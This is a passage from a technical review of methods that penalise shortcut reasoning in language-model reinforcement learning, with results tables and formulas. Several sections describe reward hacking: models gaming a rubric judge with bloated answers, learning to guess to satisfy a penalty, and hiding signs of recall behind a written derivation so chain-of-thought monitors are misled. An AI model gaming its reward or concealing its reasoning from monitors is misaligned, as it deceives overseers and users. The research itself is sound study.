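| Then HIPPO | 55.5 | 55.4 |

HIPPO had the best average in both cases. Most of the medical model's lead over ordinary RLVR comes from two narrow tests, on genetics and molecular biology. On the other four tests, it leads by about half a point on average. The mathematics model's largest gain was 3.4 points, on the non-mathematical questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Lin and colleagues didn't try the same pass mark with references written without a hint, so it's unclear how much the hint contributes.

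The pass mark seems important. On MedQA, HIPPO scored 61.7 with the usual weight of 0.25 and 62.0 with half that. With the raw win rate as the reward, it scored 58.3, apparently below ordinary RLVR's 61.2. Lin and colleagues explain this by their theory, in which the best scoring rule gives only 0 or 1. A simpler explanation is that raw win rates rarely tie, so they separate equally sound responses, as a forced ranking does.

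Lin and colleagues also had Gemini-3.1-Pro compare the reasoning in correct MedQA responses from before and after reinforcement learning. It rated the reasoning worse after ordinary RLVR than before, and best after HIPPO. In one example, a child has violent coughing fits, and the question asks which medium would grow the bacterium responsible. The model trained with ordinary RLVR names the wrong bacterium and attributes the right one's toxin to it, but still chooses the correct medium. The HIPPO model correctly identifies whooping cough. Lin and colleagues call its derivation reliable, but the response confuses pertussis toxin with pertactin, a different protein.

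They also report that hinted references make the judge's preferences less likely to form cycles. Part of this improvement comes from how they counted cycles. In ordinary comparisons, the judge decided all three pairs among three responses. With a hinted reference in the middle, it decided only two pairs, and the other two responses' scores against the hinted set determined the third, which made a contradiction less likely.

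### Do hinted responses resemble natural shortcuts?

HIPPO relies on hinted responses being similar to those a model writes when it remembers an answer. If hinted responses are much worse, a natural shortcut can beat most of them and pass. If they are as good as sound derivations, whether a sound derivation passes depends on chance. With an even chance in each of eight independent comparisons, it would win more than half of them only 36 per cent of the time.

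Hinted responses seem to contain worse reasoning than natural shortcuts. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the hint lowered the quality of reasoning more than ordinary RLVR on remembered questions did. Different kinds of flaw also tended to occur together more often in hinted responses, with an average agreement of 0.74 compared with 0.69. Lin and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a weak judge needs to notice only one of several flaws. But it also makes these responses easier negatives, and a natural shortcut with a single flaw might be a harder one.

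Their tests of memorisation are less convincing than they appear. One measures how surprising the model finds a response when the answer comes first and when the reasoning comes first:

Δ = [K(answer) + K(reasoning | answer)] − [K(reasoning) + K(answer | reasoning)],

where K is the negative log-probability. On the DeepScaleR training questions, Δ fell from 14.84 in the original model to 0.93 after reinforcement learning. On MATH-500, which Lin and colleagues treat as unseen, it fell from 13.72 to 4.28. They conclude that the model was working backwards from the answer on about half of the DeepScaleR questions.

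For any consistent probability distribution, however, the two sums are equal, because both give the probability of the answer and the reasoning together. Δ therefore measures how differently the model treats the two orders, and training on bare answers may have made answer-first text more familiar. An average near zero also doesn't imply an even split between two kinds of response. The model may have already seen MATH-500, since Lin and colleagues cite evidence that a related Qwen model can reproduce up to 54.6 per cent of MATH prompts.

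In a second test, the trained model gave the correct answer a high probability in its early layers, from the start of a response. This is better evidence of recall, but it doesn't show that the resulting text resembles hinted text. The simulated memory may also be unusual, because earlier training that included a question may also have included a worked solution, and the model could then reproduce sound reasoning as well as the answer.

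Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, provide independent evidence about reasoning that a model writes after seeing the answer. They describe this reasoning as linear, confident and unexploratory, but it doesn't necessarily look worse. They measured the answer's influence by calculating how much seeing it reduced the model's uncertainty about each token. When they instructed the model to hide the answer until the end, fewer of the answer's words appeared in the reasoning, but the answer's influence increased. A judge that reads only the text could therefore prefer a rationalisation that depends more on the answer. The study used general chat requests, so the effect may differ on questions with short, checkable answers.

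*Negative Self-Distillation* (Pei, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect on competition mathematics. A model trained to match the predictions it makes when shown the worked solution used words like "wait" that signal reconsideration 2.2 times per response, instead of 3.6. HIPPO's judge might therefore recognise hinted responses partly by their confident tone, and reward ordinary responses for sounding hesitant.

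Other researchers also treat reasoning as post hoc if the model can see the answer. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) trains a model to reason post hoc by putting the answer in the prompt and using the same reasoning text as for an ordinary model. Only the prompt differs, so no judge could detect the fault from the reasoning text. *See, Think, Learn* (2025) instead shows the model the correct answer so that it can explain accurately why the other options are wrong, then trains it on those explanations with the answer removed from the prompt.

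Knowing the answer can lead a model to reason well or badly. HIPPO's hinted responses are best treated as mostly poor references, not faithful copies of memorised reasoning.

### EVAN: hiding the evidence

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives*, elicit negatives by removing information instead of adding it. The models they train can answer questions about images but sometimes rely on language patterns without properly using the picture.

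Their method, EVAN, begins by finding questions on which the model depends on the image. Let ℓ be the average log-probability per token of a correct response. Leaving out a small constant in the denominator, the dependence score is

s = (ℓ(with image) − ℓ(with blank image)) / (−ℓ(with blank image)).

If ℓ is −0.4 with the image and −1.0 with a blank image, the score s is 0.6. Liu and colleagues select a fifth of the training questions, favouring those with high scores but balancing the selection across subjects. If they had taken only the highest-scoring questions, more than half would have been about tables and charts.

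They then divide each selected image into small squares, calculate how strongly the pixels in each square affect s, and black out the most influential half. In one example, the question is how long a train stops at Burlington. The timetable shows that it arrives at 12:55 and leaves at 1:10, but the mask hides the arrival time and most of the departure time. The model makes up both times and answers one hour.

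Masking lowered accuracy on the selected questions from 88.3 to 66.3 per cent. Some of the remaining correct answers may be shortcut successes, although the model could also have worked them out from the visible half of the image. EVAN discards them all and randomly picks one response with a wrong answer. It adds this response to the ordinary group only if two conditions hold:

- Given the full image, its average log-probability is higher than that of the least likely ordinary response.
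- It is no longer than the longest ordinary response.

If the chosen response fails, EVAN doesn't try another. In the run with a 3-billion-parameter model, 17.1 per cent of the 22,864 candidates passed.

The update pairs the added response with the full image, so the model learns not to invent a time when it can read one. The response gets the advantage

A = −(smallest absolute advantage in the ordinary group).

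In a group with six correct answers out of eight, an ordinary wrong answer gets −1.73 and the added one gets −0.58. The penalty on the added answer is limited because the model wrote it under a different input, so a full penalty could destabilise training. When Liu and colleagues removed the limit, the model's choice of words narrowed sharply late in training and its gradients surged. When they removed the conditions on likelihood and length, responses grew rapidly longer and each update changed the model more.

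Liu and colleagues compared EVAN with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, on nine tests. Average accuracy rose from 50.3 to 51.6 with 3 billion parameters, from 56.5 to 57.9 with 7 billion and from 71.9 to 73.0 with 8 billion. For the smallest model, they also changed how they produced the extra response:

| Image shown for the extra response | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No extra response (DAPO) | 50.3 |
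| Full image | 50.7 |
| Random half blacked out | 50.8 |
| Whole image blacked out | 50.9 |
| Most influential half blacked out (EVAN) | 51.6 |

Hiding the most influential half worked best, but each setting was trained only once and the differences were less than a point. The reported confidence intervals cover only the randomness in sampling answers from one trained model. EVAN lengthened training of the 7-billion-parameter model by 1.9 per cent, and preparing the images took about 31 GPU-hours. Together these add about 23 per cent to the GPU time of the ordinary run.

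Every negative that EVAN adds has a wrong answer, so the method discourages answering without the evidence but doesn't directly penalise correct answers reached that way. A lucky guess in the ordinary group keeps its full positive advantage. The training might still make such guesses less common, but Liu and colleagues didn't count correct answers that lacked visual support. Their most relevant test uses images altered to contradict general knowledge, so a model that relies on general knowledge instead of the image answers wrongly. Accuracy on this test rose from 81.6 to 85.0 per cent, almost entirely on questions about size, with little change on colour.

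### StructReward: changing one step

In *StructReward*, Li, Sun and Zhao (2026) construct negatives by taking one of the current model's responses that has the right final answer and having a stronger model rewrite exactly one step. A program then checks that only one step has changed materially and that it can still parse the response.

In the divisor derivation, the stronger model might change "4 × 3 × 2" to "4 × 3 × 3" and leave the final answer of 24. The altered derivation closely resembles the original but no longer supports its answer. Li and colleagues don't explicitly require the final answer to stay the same, but it normally should, because the rest of the response is left unchanged.

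The program checks that a step has changed, not that it has become wrong, so some rewritten steps could be equally valid. The edited responses may also be easier to detect than natural shortcuts, because an edited step may plainly contradict the next line, while a model justifying a remembered answer may alter several steps to fit it.

These edited responses appear in the prompts for two supervised tasks, in which the model either finds an error or chooses the correct version from a pair, so training never directly lowers their probability. The reinforcement-learning step uses only the model's own responses, with a separate reward for matching the intermediate results of a reference solution. A correctly formatted response with the right answer receives a reward of up to 1.21 if all its steps match and 0.35 if none do, compared with 0.10 for a wrong answer.

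A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 64.4 accuracy on four tests with the edited responses and 63.0 without them. Both figures come from single runs, and Li and colleagues caution against treating small gaps as statistically significant. They also didn't test whether learning to spot altered steps led the model to write fewer flawed ones.

The methods differ most in what they do with the negative:

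| Method | Answer in the negative | Would the current model write it? | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPPO | Correct, because the prompt supplies it | With the hint, yes. Without it, unknown | Reference for judging other responses |
| EVAN | Wrong | Plausible with the full image, after filtering | Small negative advantage |
| StructReward | Usually correct | All but one step, which a stronger model writes | Example in error-detection tasks |

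Only EVAN directly penalises the negatives it makes, and those negatives have wrong answers. HIPPO can penalise correct answers reached by shortcuts, but only when they occur in the model's ordinary responses.

### Responses the model would rarely write

A developer could instead penalise hinted or edited responses directly, for example by using them as the rejected responses in preference pairs. But most of the update might then go towards suppressing text that the model would hardly ever produce.

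If a model gives a token probability p, an update that penalises the token lowers its score in proportion to 1 − p. In ordinary training, the model samples the token a fraction p of the time, so the average decrease is proportional to p(1 − p). If the developer supplies the token every time, the average decrease is 1/p times as large, which is about three times when p is 0.3 and a thousand times when p is 0.001.

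The same update raises the score of every other token in proportion to its probability, so the most likely tokens gain the most. Repeatedly penalising rare text can therefore narrow the model's choices without changing any of its actual habits. This is a plausible explanation for the narrowing that Liu and colleagues saw without their limit. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) raises a related problem. If every response in a group fails, training has no good response to indicate where the lost probability should go.

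In principle, a developer can correct for the changed input by weighting each response by its probability under the ordinary input divided by its probability under the changed one. Suppose a response of 200 tokens has an average log-probability of −0.4 per token under the changed input, which hides the evidence, and −0.5 under the ordinary input, which shows it. Its weight would be e^(−20), or about two billionths, so the response would have almost no effect on training. EVAN doesn't apply this weight and relies on its filter and limit instead.

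The filter removes some unsuitable text, but it also discards some responses that look like ordinary mistakes. GPT-5.5 examined 100 responses that failed the likelihood condition and found that 30 contained degenerate text, 10 described the mask, and the other 60 had neither problem. It found neither problem in 250 responses that passed.

Pei and colleagues avoid unfamiliar text by penalising tokens in the model's own responses. The model first writes a description of careless reasoning suited to the question. A frozen copy then calculates the probability of each token in an ordinary response, once with that description in the prompt and once without it. The penalty for a token is

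max(0, p_careless − p_plain) / (2 − p_current),

where p_current is the probability that the model in training gives the token. If the careless prompt raises a token's probability from 0.3 to 0.5 and p_current is 0.3, the penalty is about 0.12. If the prompt lowers its probability, the penalty is zero. The denominator stays between 1 and 2, so the penalty cannot grow without limit, as it can in older methods that make chosen tokens less likely. Training still became unstable when Pei and colleagues removed a term that kept the model close to its starting point.

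This method uses no answer key, so it can penalise parts of both correct and incorrect responses. It raised the average score of a 4-billion-parameter model on seven mathematics tests by 7.5 points. But when Pei and colleagues replaced the description of careless reasoning with irrelevant Wikipedia articles, the results remained competitive, so the gain may come mostly from something other than discouraging carelessness.

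## What penalising correct answers can damage

A response that reaches the correct answer by a shortcut has the same final answer as a correct, grounded response to the same question, and the two often share many sound steps. An update that makes the shortcut response less likely can therefore make the grounded one less likely too. GRPO's negative advantages can have this effect even without a pairwise loss.

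### Correct responses that lose probability

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, measured the problem in ordinary GRPO. For each question, they sampled eight responses, applied a single update and calculated how much the log-probability of the correct responses had changed. They restored the original model before the next question. They used mathematics questions, three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and only groups of responses that contained both right and wrong answers.

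The update should make correct responses more likely, but on some questions their likelihood barely rose, and on others it fell. Deng and colleagues call both outcomes lazy likelihood displacement. When they repeated the update without penalising wrong responses, the likelihood of correct ones generally rose much more, and on many of the worst-affected questions it rose several times as much.

Wrong responses to those questions tended to be nearly right. In one of the paper's examples, the question is how many odd primes are below 30, and the answer is nine. A wrong response lists all the primes correctly but stops its list of odd numbers at 27, so it omits 29 and answers eight. Almost all of its text would fit a correct response, yet GRPO penalises every token equally.

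Deng and colleagues derive how much a penalty on one token of a wrong response affects the correct responses:

influence of token k′ = Σ α(k, k′) × ⟨h_k, h_k′⟩,

where the sum runs over every token k of the correct responses. The vector h is the model's hidden state just before a token, so the product ⟨h_k, h_k′⟩ is large when the two contexts are similar. The weight α compares the model's prediction errors at the two positions. A prediction error has one entry for each possible token: 1 minus its probability for the token that the response used, and minus its probability for every other token.

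Suppose only two words are possible, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 in both contexts. If both responses use the first word, both errors are (0.4, −0.4) and α is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32, so penalising the word in the wrong response also lowers that word's probability in the correct one. If the wrong response uses the second word instead, its error is (−0.6, 0.6) and α is −0.48, so the penalty makes the correct response more likely.

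Unlike a wrong response, a shortcut success has the same final answer as a sound derivation, so penalising its final "24" also lowers the probability of "24" at the end of the sound derivation. This is an inference from the mechanism, because the negatives in these experiments were wrong answers. In a similar case among the printed examples, however, the checker had rejected a response that gave the right answer in the wrong format, and the correct responses to that question were among those that gained the least probability.

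In the group of eight responses to the divisor question, the six correct responses have a total advantage of +3.46 in ordinary training. If the developer scores the three shortcuts as wrong, the derivations contribute +3.87 and the shortcuts −2.32, so the total advantage for answering 24 falls to +1.55. In a group of five derivations and three shortcuts, the total would be zero with the same scoring. This weaker reinforcement of correct answers may be one reason why accuracy rose more slowly at first when Ding and colleagues scored flawed successes as wrong.

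A sound step can fare worse than the answer. Suppose two of the three shortcuts begin by listing divisors, and only one of the three derivations does. The derivation contributes +1.29 and the two shortcuts together contribute −1.55, so training discourages listing divisors, even though it is a good way to start. These sums assume that all responses have equal weight and that the shared text appears in similar contexts.

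### Sparing the shared tokens

Deng and colleagues propose a remedy called NTHR, which reduces the penalty on tokens whose influence on the correct responses exceeds a threshold. For each correct response, the method calculates the average influence of its tokens on the group's correct responses. The threshold is the smallest of these averages multiplied by a constant. In the prime-number example, the tokens above the threshold included "odd", "prime" and "intersection".

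In the single-update test, removing the penalty from these tokens made the correct responses gain more on every question shown. Removing it from the same number of random tokens helped only a little. This is good evidence that the method finds the tokens responsible.

The evidence that it improves accuracy is weaker. The table gives average scores over all five mathematics tests and over the three larger ones (MATH-500, Minerva and OlympiadBench).

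| Model | GRPO, all five | NTHR, all five | GRPO, three larger | NTHR, three larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 11.7 | 12.7 | 17.0 | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 28.5 | 33.0 | 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 41.1 | 41.9 | 45.0 | 45.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, harder training data | 37.8 | 39.6 | 45.6 | 44.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.9 | 36.3 | 42.6 | 41.3 |

The other two tests have so few questions that one answer is worth 3.3 points on AIME and 2.5 on AMC. The 3-billion-parameter model leads because it got six more answers right on these two tests, and it did worse on the larger ones. Each score also comes from a single answer per question.

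If applied to a correct answer reached by a shortcut, NTHR might spare the answer and the sound steps while still penalising the invented rule. It can find the shared tokens without a judge, but a judge would still have to identify the shortcut. Deng and colleagues didn't test this use.

Dropping all penalties isn't a good solution either. When Deng and colleagues did this throughout training, the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B fell from 41.1 to 39.8. Lin and Han (2026), in *Surgical Post-Training*, show another drawback of training only on good responses. They took wrong responses from Qwen3-8B and had Gemini 2.5 Pro correct the faulty steps with as few changes as possible. Training on the corrected versions alone also made the original wrong ones more likely. If a response consists of a shared opening and its own ending, then

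∇ log π(response) = ∇ log π(opening) + ∇ log π(ending | opening),

and the first term is the same for both versions. By the same reasoning, rewarding a derivation can also strengthen a shortcut that starts the same way.

Lin and Han also trained on the pairs with DPO. The wrong versions became much less likely, while the corrected ones stopped gaining late in training. They prefer a loss that treats the two separately:

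L = −log σ(r⁺) − log σ(−r⁻),

where r⁺ and r⁻ are proportional to how much the log-probability of the corrected and wrong versions has risen since training began. If the corrected version becomes less likely, its own term grows, even if the gap between the two is widening. These pairs also contrast right answers with wrong ones.

### Training only on wrong answers

Results from Zhu and colleagues seem to be a reason not to worry about penalties. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on MATH using only wrong responses, and both models improved even though training never directly reinforced a correct answer. With its thinking mode switched off, Qwen3-4B solved 94.0 per cent of the MATH test problems at the first attempt and 98.0 per cent within 64 attempts. Training it with GRPO gave 93.9 and 98.2 per cent.

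Training only on correct responses worked less well. It didn't improve Qwen3-4B. It made Qwen2.5-Math-7B more accurate on a single attempt, but with more than eight attempts the trained model solved fewer problems than the untrained one. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety, because rewarding one correct solution suppresses other valid ones. A penalty instead shifts probability from the penalised response to others the model was already likely to produce.

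That explanation depends on the alternatives being better than the response that loses probability. Suppose the model has written "the number of divisors is", and the probability of the next token is 60 per cent for "24", 25 per cent for "20" and 15 per cent for "18". Under Zhu and colleagues' simplified loss, penalising one of these tokens changes all three scores in proportion to the following amounts.

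| Token penalised | Change to "24" | Change to "20" | Change to "18" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "20", in a wrong response | +0.15 | −0.19 | +0.04 |
| "24", in a shortcut success | −0.24 | +0.15 | +0.09 |

Penalising a wrong answer mostly makes the right one more likely. Penalising a faulty step may work the same way, since the likeliest alternative to an invented rule could well be a sound calculation. But a penalty on the whole response also penalises the correct answer, which can only make wrong answers more likely, because every alternative to it is wrong.

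Both models were also strong to begin with. In its thinking mode, Qwen3-4B already solved 94.5 per cent of the MATH problems at the first attempt, so the penalties may mainly have brought out existing ability.

### A penalty that fell on sound derivations

A penalty can also do harm because its rule is wrong. Some detectors treat a model as suspect if it settles on its answer early. A much cruder version of this idea penalises any reasoning that contains the answer. Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) tested such a rule in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*.

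In one experiment, the language model Kimi K2 wrote 50 reward functions. Each training run combined one of these functions with three fixed rewards for correctness and format, and trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on GSM8K for 500 steps with groups of four responses. One function gave −1 if the correct answer appeared anywhere in the reasoning and +1 if it didn't.

The model learned to keep the correct number out of its reasoning and then guess at the end. Its accuracy was 5.5 per cent, compared with 43.8 per cent with the fixed rewards alone. Its F1 score, which here combines the share of readable answers that are right with how often the model gives a readable answer, was 0.105 instead of 0.609. Each function had only one run, but the collapse is unlikely to be due to chance, because F1 varied only from 0.771 to 0.795 when Ahmadi and colleagues trained their best combination of rewards with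 three random seeds.

They blame penalties that apply whether or not the answer is correct and that outweigh the other rewards before the model has learned to do well. The reward sizes suggest a more specific cause. The correctness reward also gives partial credit for a near miss, so the two rewards add up as follows.

| Response | Correctness | Answer in reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, reasoning states the answer | +3 | −1 | +2 |
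| Correct, reasoning avoids it | +3 | +1 | +4 |
| Within 10 per cent, reasoning avoids it | +0.9 | +1 | +1.9 |
| Wrong by more than 20 per cent, reasoning avoids it | −1.5 | +1 | −0.5 |

A near miss that avoided the correct number earned almost as much as an ordinary correct derivation. When all four answers in a group were correct and well formatted, only the penalty distinguished them. If one response avoided the number and three stated it, the one that avoided it got an advantage of +1.73 and the others got −0.58 each.

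Applying the penalty only to correct answers would remove the bonus for near misses, but it would still discourage ordinary derivations, which nearly always state their result. In general, making a bonus or penalty depend on correctness doesn't protect much. The worst of the 50 reward functions gave its bonus only for correct answers, and gave the largest bonus when the reasoning was 30 words or fewer. The model trained with it wrote almost no reasoning and got 1,270 of 1,319 questions wrong.

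### Text written for the judge

A judge that reads the whole response is harder to mislead than Kimi K2's rule, which was a few lines of code. But training reinforces whatever the judge rewards, including responses it rewards by mistake. Judge error rates measured on responses written before training can therefore understate how often a trained model misleads the judge.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives a detailed example from medical advice, where no program can check the answer. A judge compares each response with a list of criteria, and the reward is a weighted sum of the criteria met. The study trained Qwen3-4B this way and measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the share of detailed criteria that a response meets, much like the training reward. Appropriateness measures whether the response gets the main decision right, using separate criteria that physicians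 wrote and that were kept out of training. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored both.

| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, where all must hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the same list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that voids it | 35.0 | 36.8 |

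With the weighted sum, coverage rose while appropriateness fell by half. The trained model wrote answers four times as long, often burying the key advice. Given only the message "My baby has a fever", it wrote more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the referral should not be buried in text. Shorter answers hardly helped. Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the drop in appropriateness, because a model could no longer make up for a missing decision by adding easy extra content.

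The incentive could be measured before training. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on average. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9, about as much as paraphrasing changed it. Developers could test a judge of reasoning in the same way, by adding an empty sentence such as "checking this confirms the result" or deleting the step the answer depends on.

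Part of the change was specific to the judge. On nearly half of the physicians' criteria, a judge from the same family as the training judge accepted the trained model's answer while DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected it, compared with about a quarter before training. FAPO's measured reduction in flaws may also be partly specific to its judge.

Methods for penalising shortcuts still use a program to check the final answer, a safeguard that medical advice lacks. In FAPO and the Groupwise Ranking Reward, a wrong answer never earns more reward than a correct one, however polished its writing. But polished writing can earn a shortcut more reward than a terse derivation. The weighted sum's effect also varied with the task, lowering appropriateness by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue but raising it by 16.0 in creative and other writing.

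### Whether graders should see the reasoning

Training pressure on a model's visible reasoning can also make that reasoning less informative about how the model reaches its answers. This matters to developers who read it to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that states its intention to cheat, which is easier to monitor than one that omits this intention from its reasoning.

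OpenAI's reinforcement learning guidelines, published on 29 September 2026, recommend that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Most judge-based methods, including FAPO, ContextRL, HIPPO and the Groupwise Ranking Reward, show a judge the reasoning and make the reward depend on its verdict. The guidelines also recommend penalising models that exploit their test environments, so they share these methods' aim of discouraging cheating but differ on what a grader should read.

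The argument for hiding the reasoning from the judge is that a model can avoid the penalty and still use the shortcut. Suppose it writes "I remember that the answer is 24" and the judge flags the response. The model could learn to derive the answer, or it could keep recalling it and write a derivation instead of the admission. Both earn the reward, but the second removes the sign of recall that a monitor or the judge could have used. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI calls direct grading of the chain of thought one of the clearest risks to monitoring. InfoCom reports in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026, in Greek) that OpenAI finds monitoring harder as models become more capable, and that it wants the criteria for passing a first agreed limit on capabilities to focus on whether developers can still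 monitor the model.

Reasoning can also become less informative when it isn't graded. When Yu and colleagues rewarded only final answers, the answers often came to depend less on the written reasoning. Jia and colleagues found more contradictions between the reasoning and the answers, and using a judge's rankings largely removed them. Many users also want the written solution itself. A student who reads a derivation needs it to be valid, however the model found the answer.

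There is limited direct evidence that grading a model's reasoning causes harm. OpenAI found that graders had accidentally seen the reasoning during some of the training of its recent models, and it presented evidence that this had not damaged monitoring. Redwood Research's outside assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agrees with the analysis. So some exposure to graders doesn't necessarily make visible reasoning useless for monitoring. But those graders weren't designed to penalise what the reasoning revealed, whereas a shortcut judge targets the passages that reveal a shortcut.

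The student and the monitor need different things from the same text. If the model recalls that the answer is 24 and then writes a flawless derivation, the text is ideal for the student but misleads the monitor. "I remember that the answer is 24" would be ideal for the monitor, but useless to the student. A developer could partly avoid this conflict by grading only a separate solution written for the reader and leaving the model's working ungraded.

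A penalty can distort a model's reasoning even if no judge reads it, as long as the reward depends on that reasoning. A penalty based on ConfLens, for example, would need no judge but would discourage reasoning that reveals an early commitment to an answer. Isomorphic perturbation testing avoids this because it checks only the final output.

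## Reducing shortcuts without penalising correct answers

Isomorphic perturbation testing prevented shortcuts in the train puzzles by changing which answers earned a reward, so it didn't need to reduce the reward for correct answers. Other methods change the questions, stop rewarding responses that only pass a check, or add a reward that should be harder to earn with a shortcut. But GRPO compares the responses in a group, so methods that give some correct responses an extra reward penalise the other correct responses by lowering their advantage.

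### Questions with fewer cheap routes

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FORT-Searcher*, write questions that give search agents few easy ways to the answer. They treat a question as a set of clues that together fit only one answer. Often a smaller set of clues, P, is already enough. Let M(P) be the fewest searches that could collect the evidence for P, and d(P) the number of searches that must follow one another because each needs a fact found by the one before. An agent that relies only on retrieved evidence then needs at least

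min over P of max(M(P), d(P))

searches. One easy set of clues can therefore make the whole question easy. Adding clues to a question that already has a single answer can't raise the true minimum number of searches, because the old route still works.

They identify four shortcut risks:

| Risk | Example | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| One source supports several clues | A single search result names a Samoan holding company and confirms several facts about it | Take facts from different sources and combine them |
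| One clue nearly identifies the answer | One of four clues, about early colour television, points to 1951 | Choose facts that fit many candidates |
| The question contains a searchable name, number or phrase | A quotation in the question leads straight to the union leader who said it | Withhold names and replace "1863" with "the second half of the nineteenth century" |
| The model already knows the answer | The model proposes Cleopatra before its first search | Choose obscure subjects |

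A strong search agent then tries to answer each draft question. If the agent needs fewer than 30 searches, the system revises the question once. Revision fixed 70 per cent of the drafts with shortcuts, but the system doesn't discard the unfixed ones for being too easy.

The first three risks can all produce grounded successes, since an answer found on one page may be fully supported by that page. Removing these routes makes the agent practise longer searches, much as removing the captions made Ye and colleagues' model practise reading pictures. Only the fourth risk directly concerns answers given without evidence.

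Deng and colleagues trained models to imitate 40,000 successful searches by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, a 35-billion-parameter model improved from 62.9 to 83.3 per cent. Much of this gain could come from imitating DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored 84.4 per cent.

A better test of the questions compared four training sets, each with 3,000 searches from the same teacher. Three sets came from existing datasets, and one of these had the same average number of retrieval calls as the set from the new questions, labelled FORT:

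| Source of questions | Average retrieval calls | Answer named before evidence | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing datasets | 30 | 8.7% | 55.7% |
| Existing datasets | 65 | 13.4% | 59.7% |
| Existing datasets | 100 | 16.1% | 60.7% |
| FORT | 100 | 9.2% | 63.9% |

With the same amount of searching, the new questions added 3.2 points. The table also shows that a long search doesn't rule out reliance on prior knowledge, because the model named the answer early more often in the longer searches from existing datasets. This happened less often with the new questions, but it still happened.

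The experiments used only imitation, so they don't show whether these questions would stop reinforcement learning from rewarding shortcuts. Obscuring clues can also make a question ambiguous. In a manual check of 50 questions that the test agent had initially failed to solve, 72 per cent had a unique answer before revision and 90 per cent afterwards. A checker with one reference answer could wrongly reject valid answers to questions without a unique answer.

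### Learning only from failures

*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* deals with checkers whose rejections are more reliable than their acceptances. In CodeContests, a set of programming tasks, on average about two out of twelve tests per problem are public. A program that fails a public test is certainly wrong, but about 21 per cent of Qwen3-4B's programs that passed the public tests were also wrong. On TACO, another set of tasks, the figure was about 65 per cent.

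The method, NOPO, treats accepted responses as unlabelled and penalises only rejected ones. For a rejected response y, the loss is

L = (2/β) log(1 + exp(βΔ)), where Δ = log π(y) − log π_ref(y).

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the starting model. The downward push on the response's log-probability is 2σ(βΔ), where σ is the logistic function. With the default β of 0.1, the push is 1 at the start, 0.54 when the log-probability has fallen by 10, and 0.09 when it has fallen by 30. The push weakens as the response becomes less likely, which limits the damage from pushing it down indefinitely. For a 400-token response, a fall of 10 averages only 0.025 per token.

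NOPO also multiplies each penalty by the share of the group that passed. In a group of eight with two failed responses, each penalty has a weight of 0.75. If every response fails, the weight is zero, because the group contains no plausible alternative to the failures. The total weight across the group is largest when half the responses fail.

Shortcuts can become more likely even when accepted responses earn no reward. Suppose a model derives an answer 40 per cent of the time, uses a successful shortcut 40 per cent of the time and fails the other 20 per cent. Under a simple update, penalising failures by 1 raises the scores of the derivation and the shortcut by 0.08 each on average and lowers the score of failure by 0.16. Rewarding successes by 1 has the same average effect. At NOPO's first update, the penalty is at full strength and the group weight changes only the size of this effect.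 As the penalties fade, NOPO's effect can differ from that of rewarding successes.

In practice, the share of accepted programs that were wrong fell from 20.7 to 16.6 per cent after training on CodeContests with NOPO, but rose with GRPO. The table shows how often at least one of K attempts passed the full set of tests.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | K = 1 | K = 16 | K = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
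| GRPO | 37.2% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
| NOPO | 26.9% | 50.5% | 67.0% |

NOPO helped the model find a correct program when it had many attempts, but GRPO was much better on a single attempt. The models were tested on the same problems they were trained on, though training used only the public tests. On three other sets of programming problems, the model trained with NOPO on CodeContests solved an average of 29.5 per cent within 16 attempts, compared with 23.3 per cent for GRPO.

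NOPO's gains depended on how many wrong responses the checker caught. On programming and logic tasks where the checks caught at least a third of wrong responses, NOPO beat GRPO by 3.0 to 6.7 points with 16 attempts. On olympiad problems, a language model acted as the checker and caught only 9 to 13 per cent of wrong responses. NOPO scored 0.9 points higher than GRPO on these problems with one model and 0.5 points lower with another.

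The false successes in these experiments had wrong answers. Even the language-model checker was instructed to reject only errors that changed the answer, so it was meant to accept correct answers reached by shortcuts. NOPO can discourage a habit of guessing because some guesses fail, but it does not penalise a recalled answer that is always right.

### Reasoning that another model can continue

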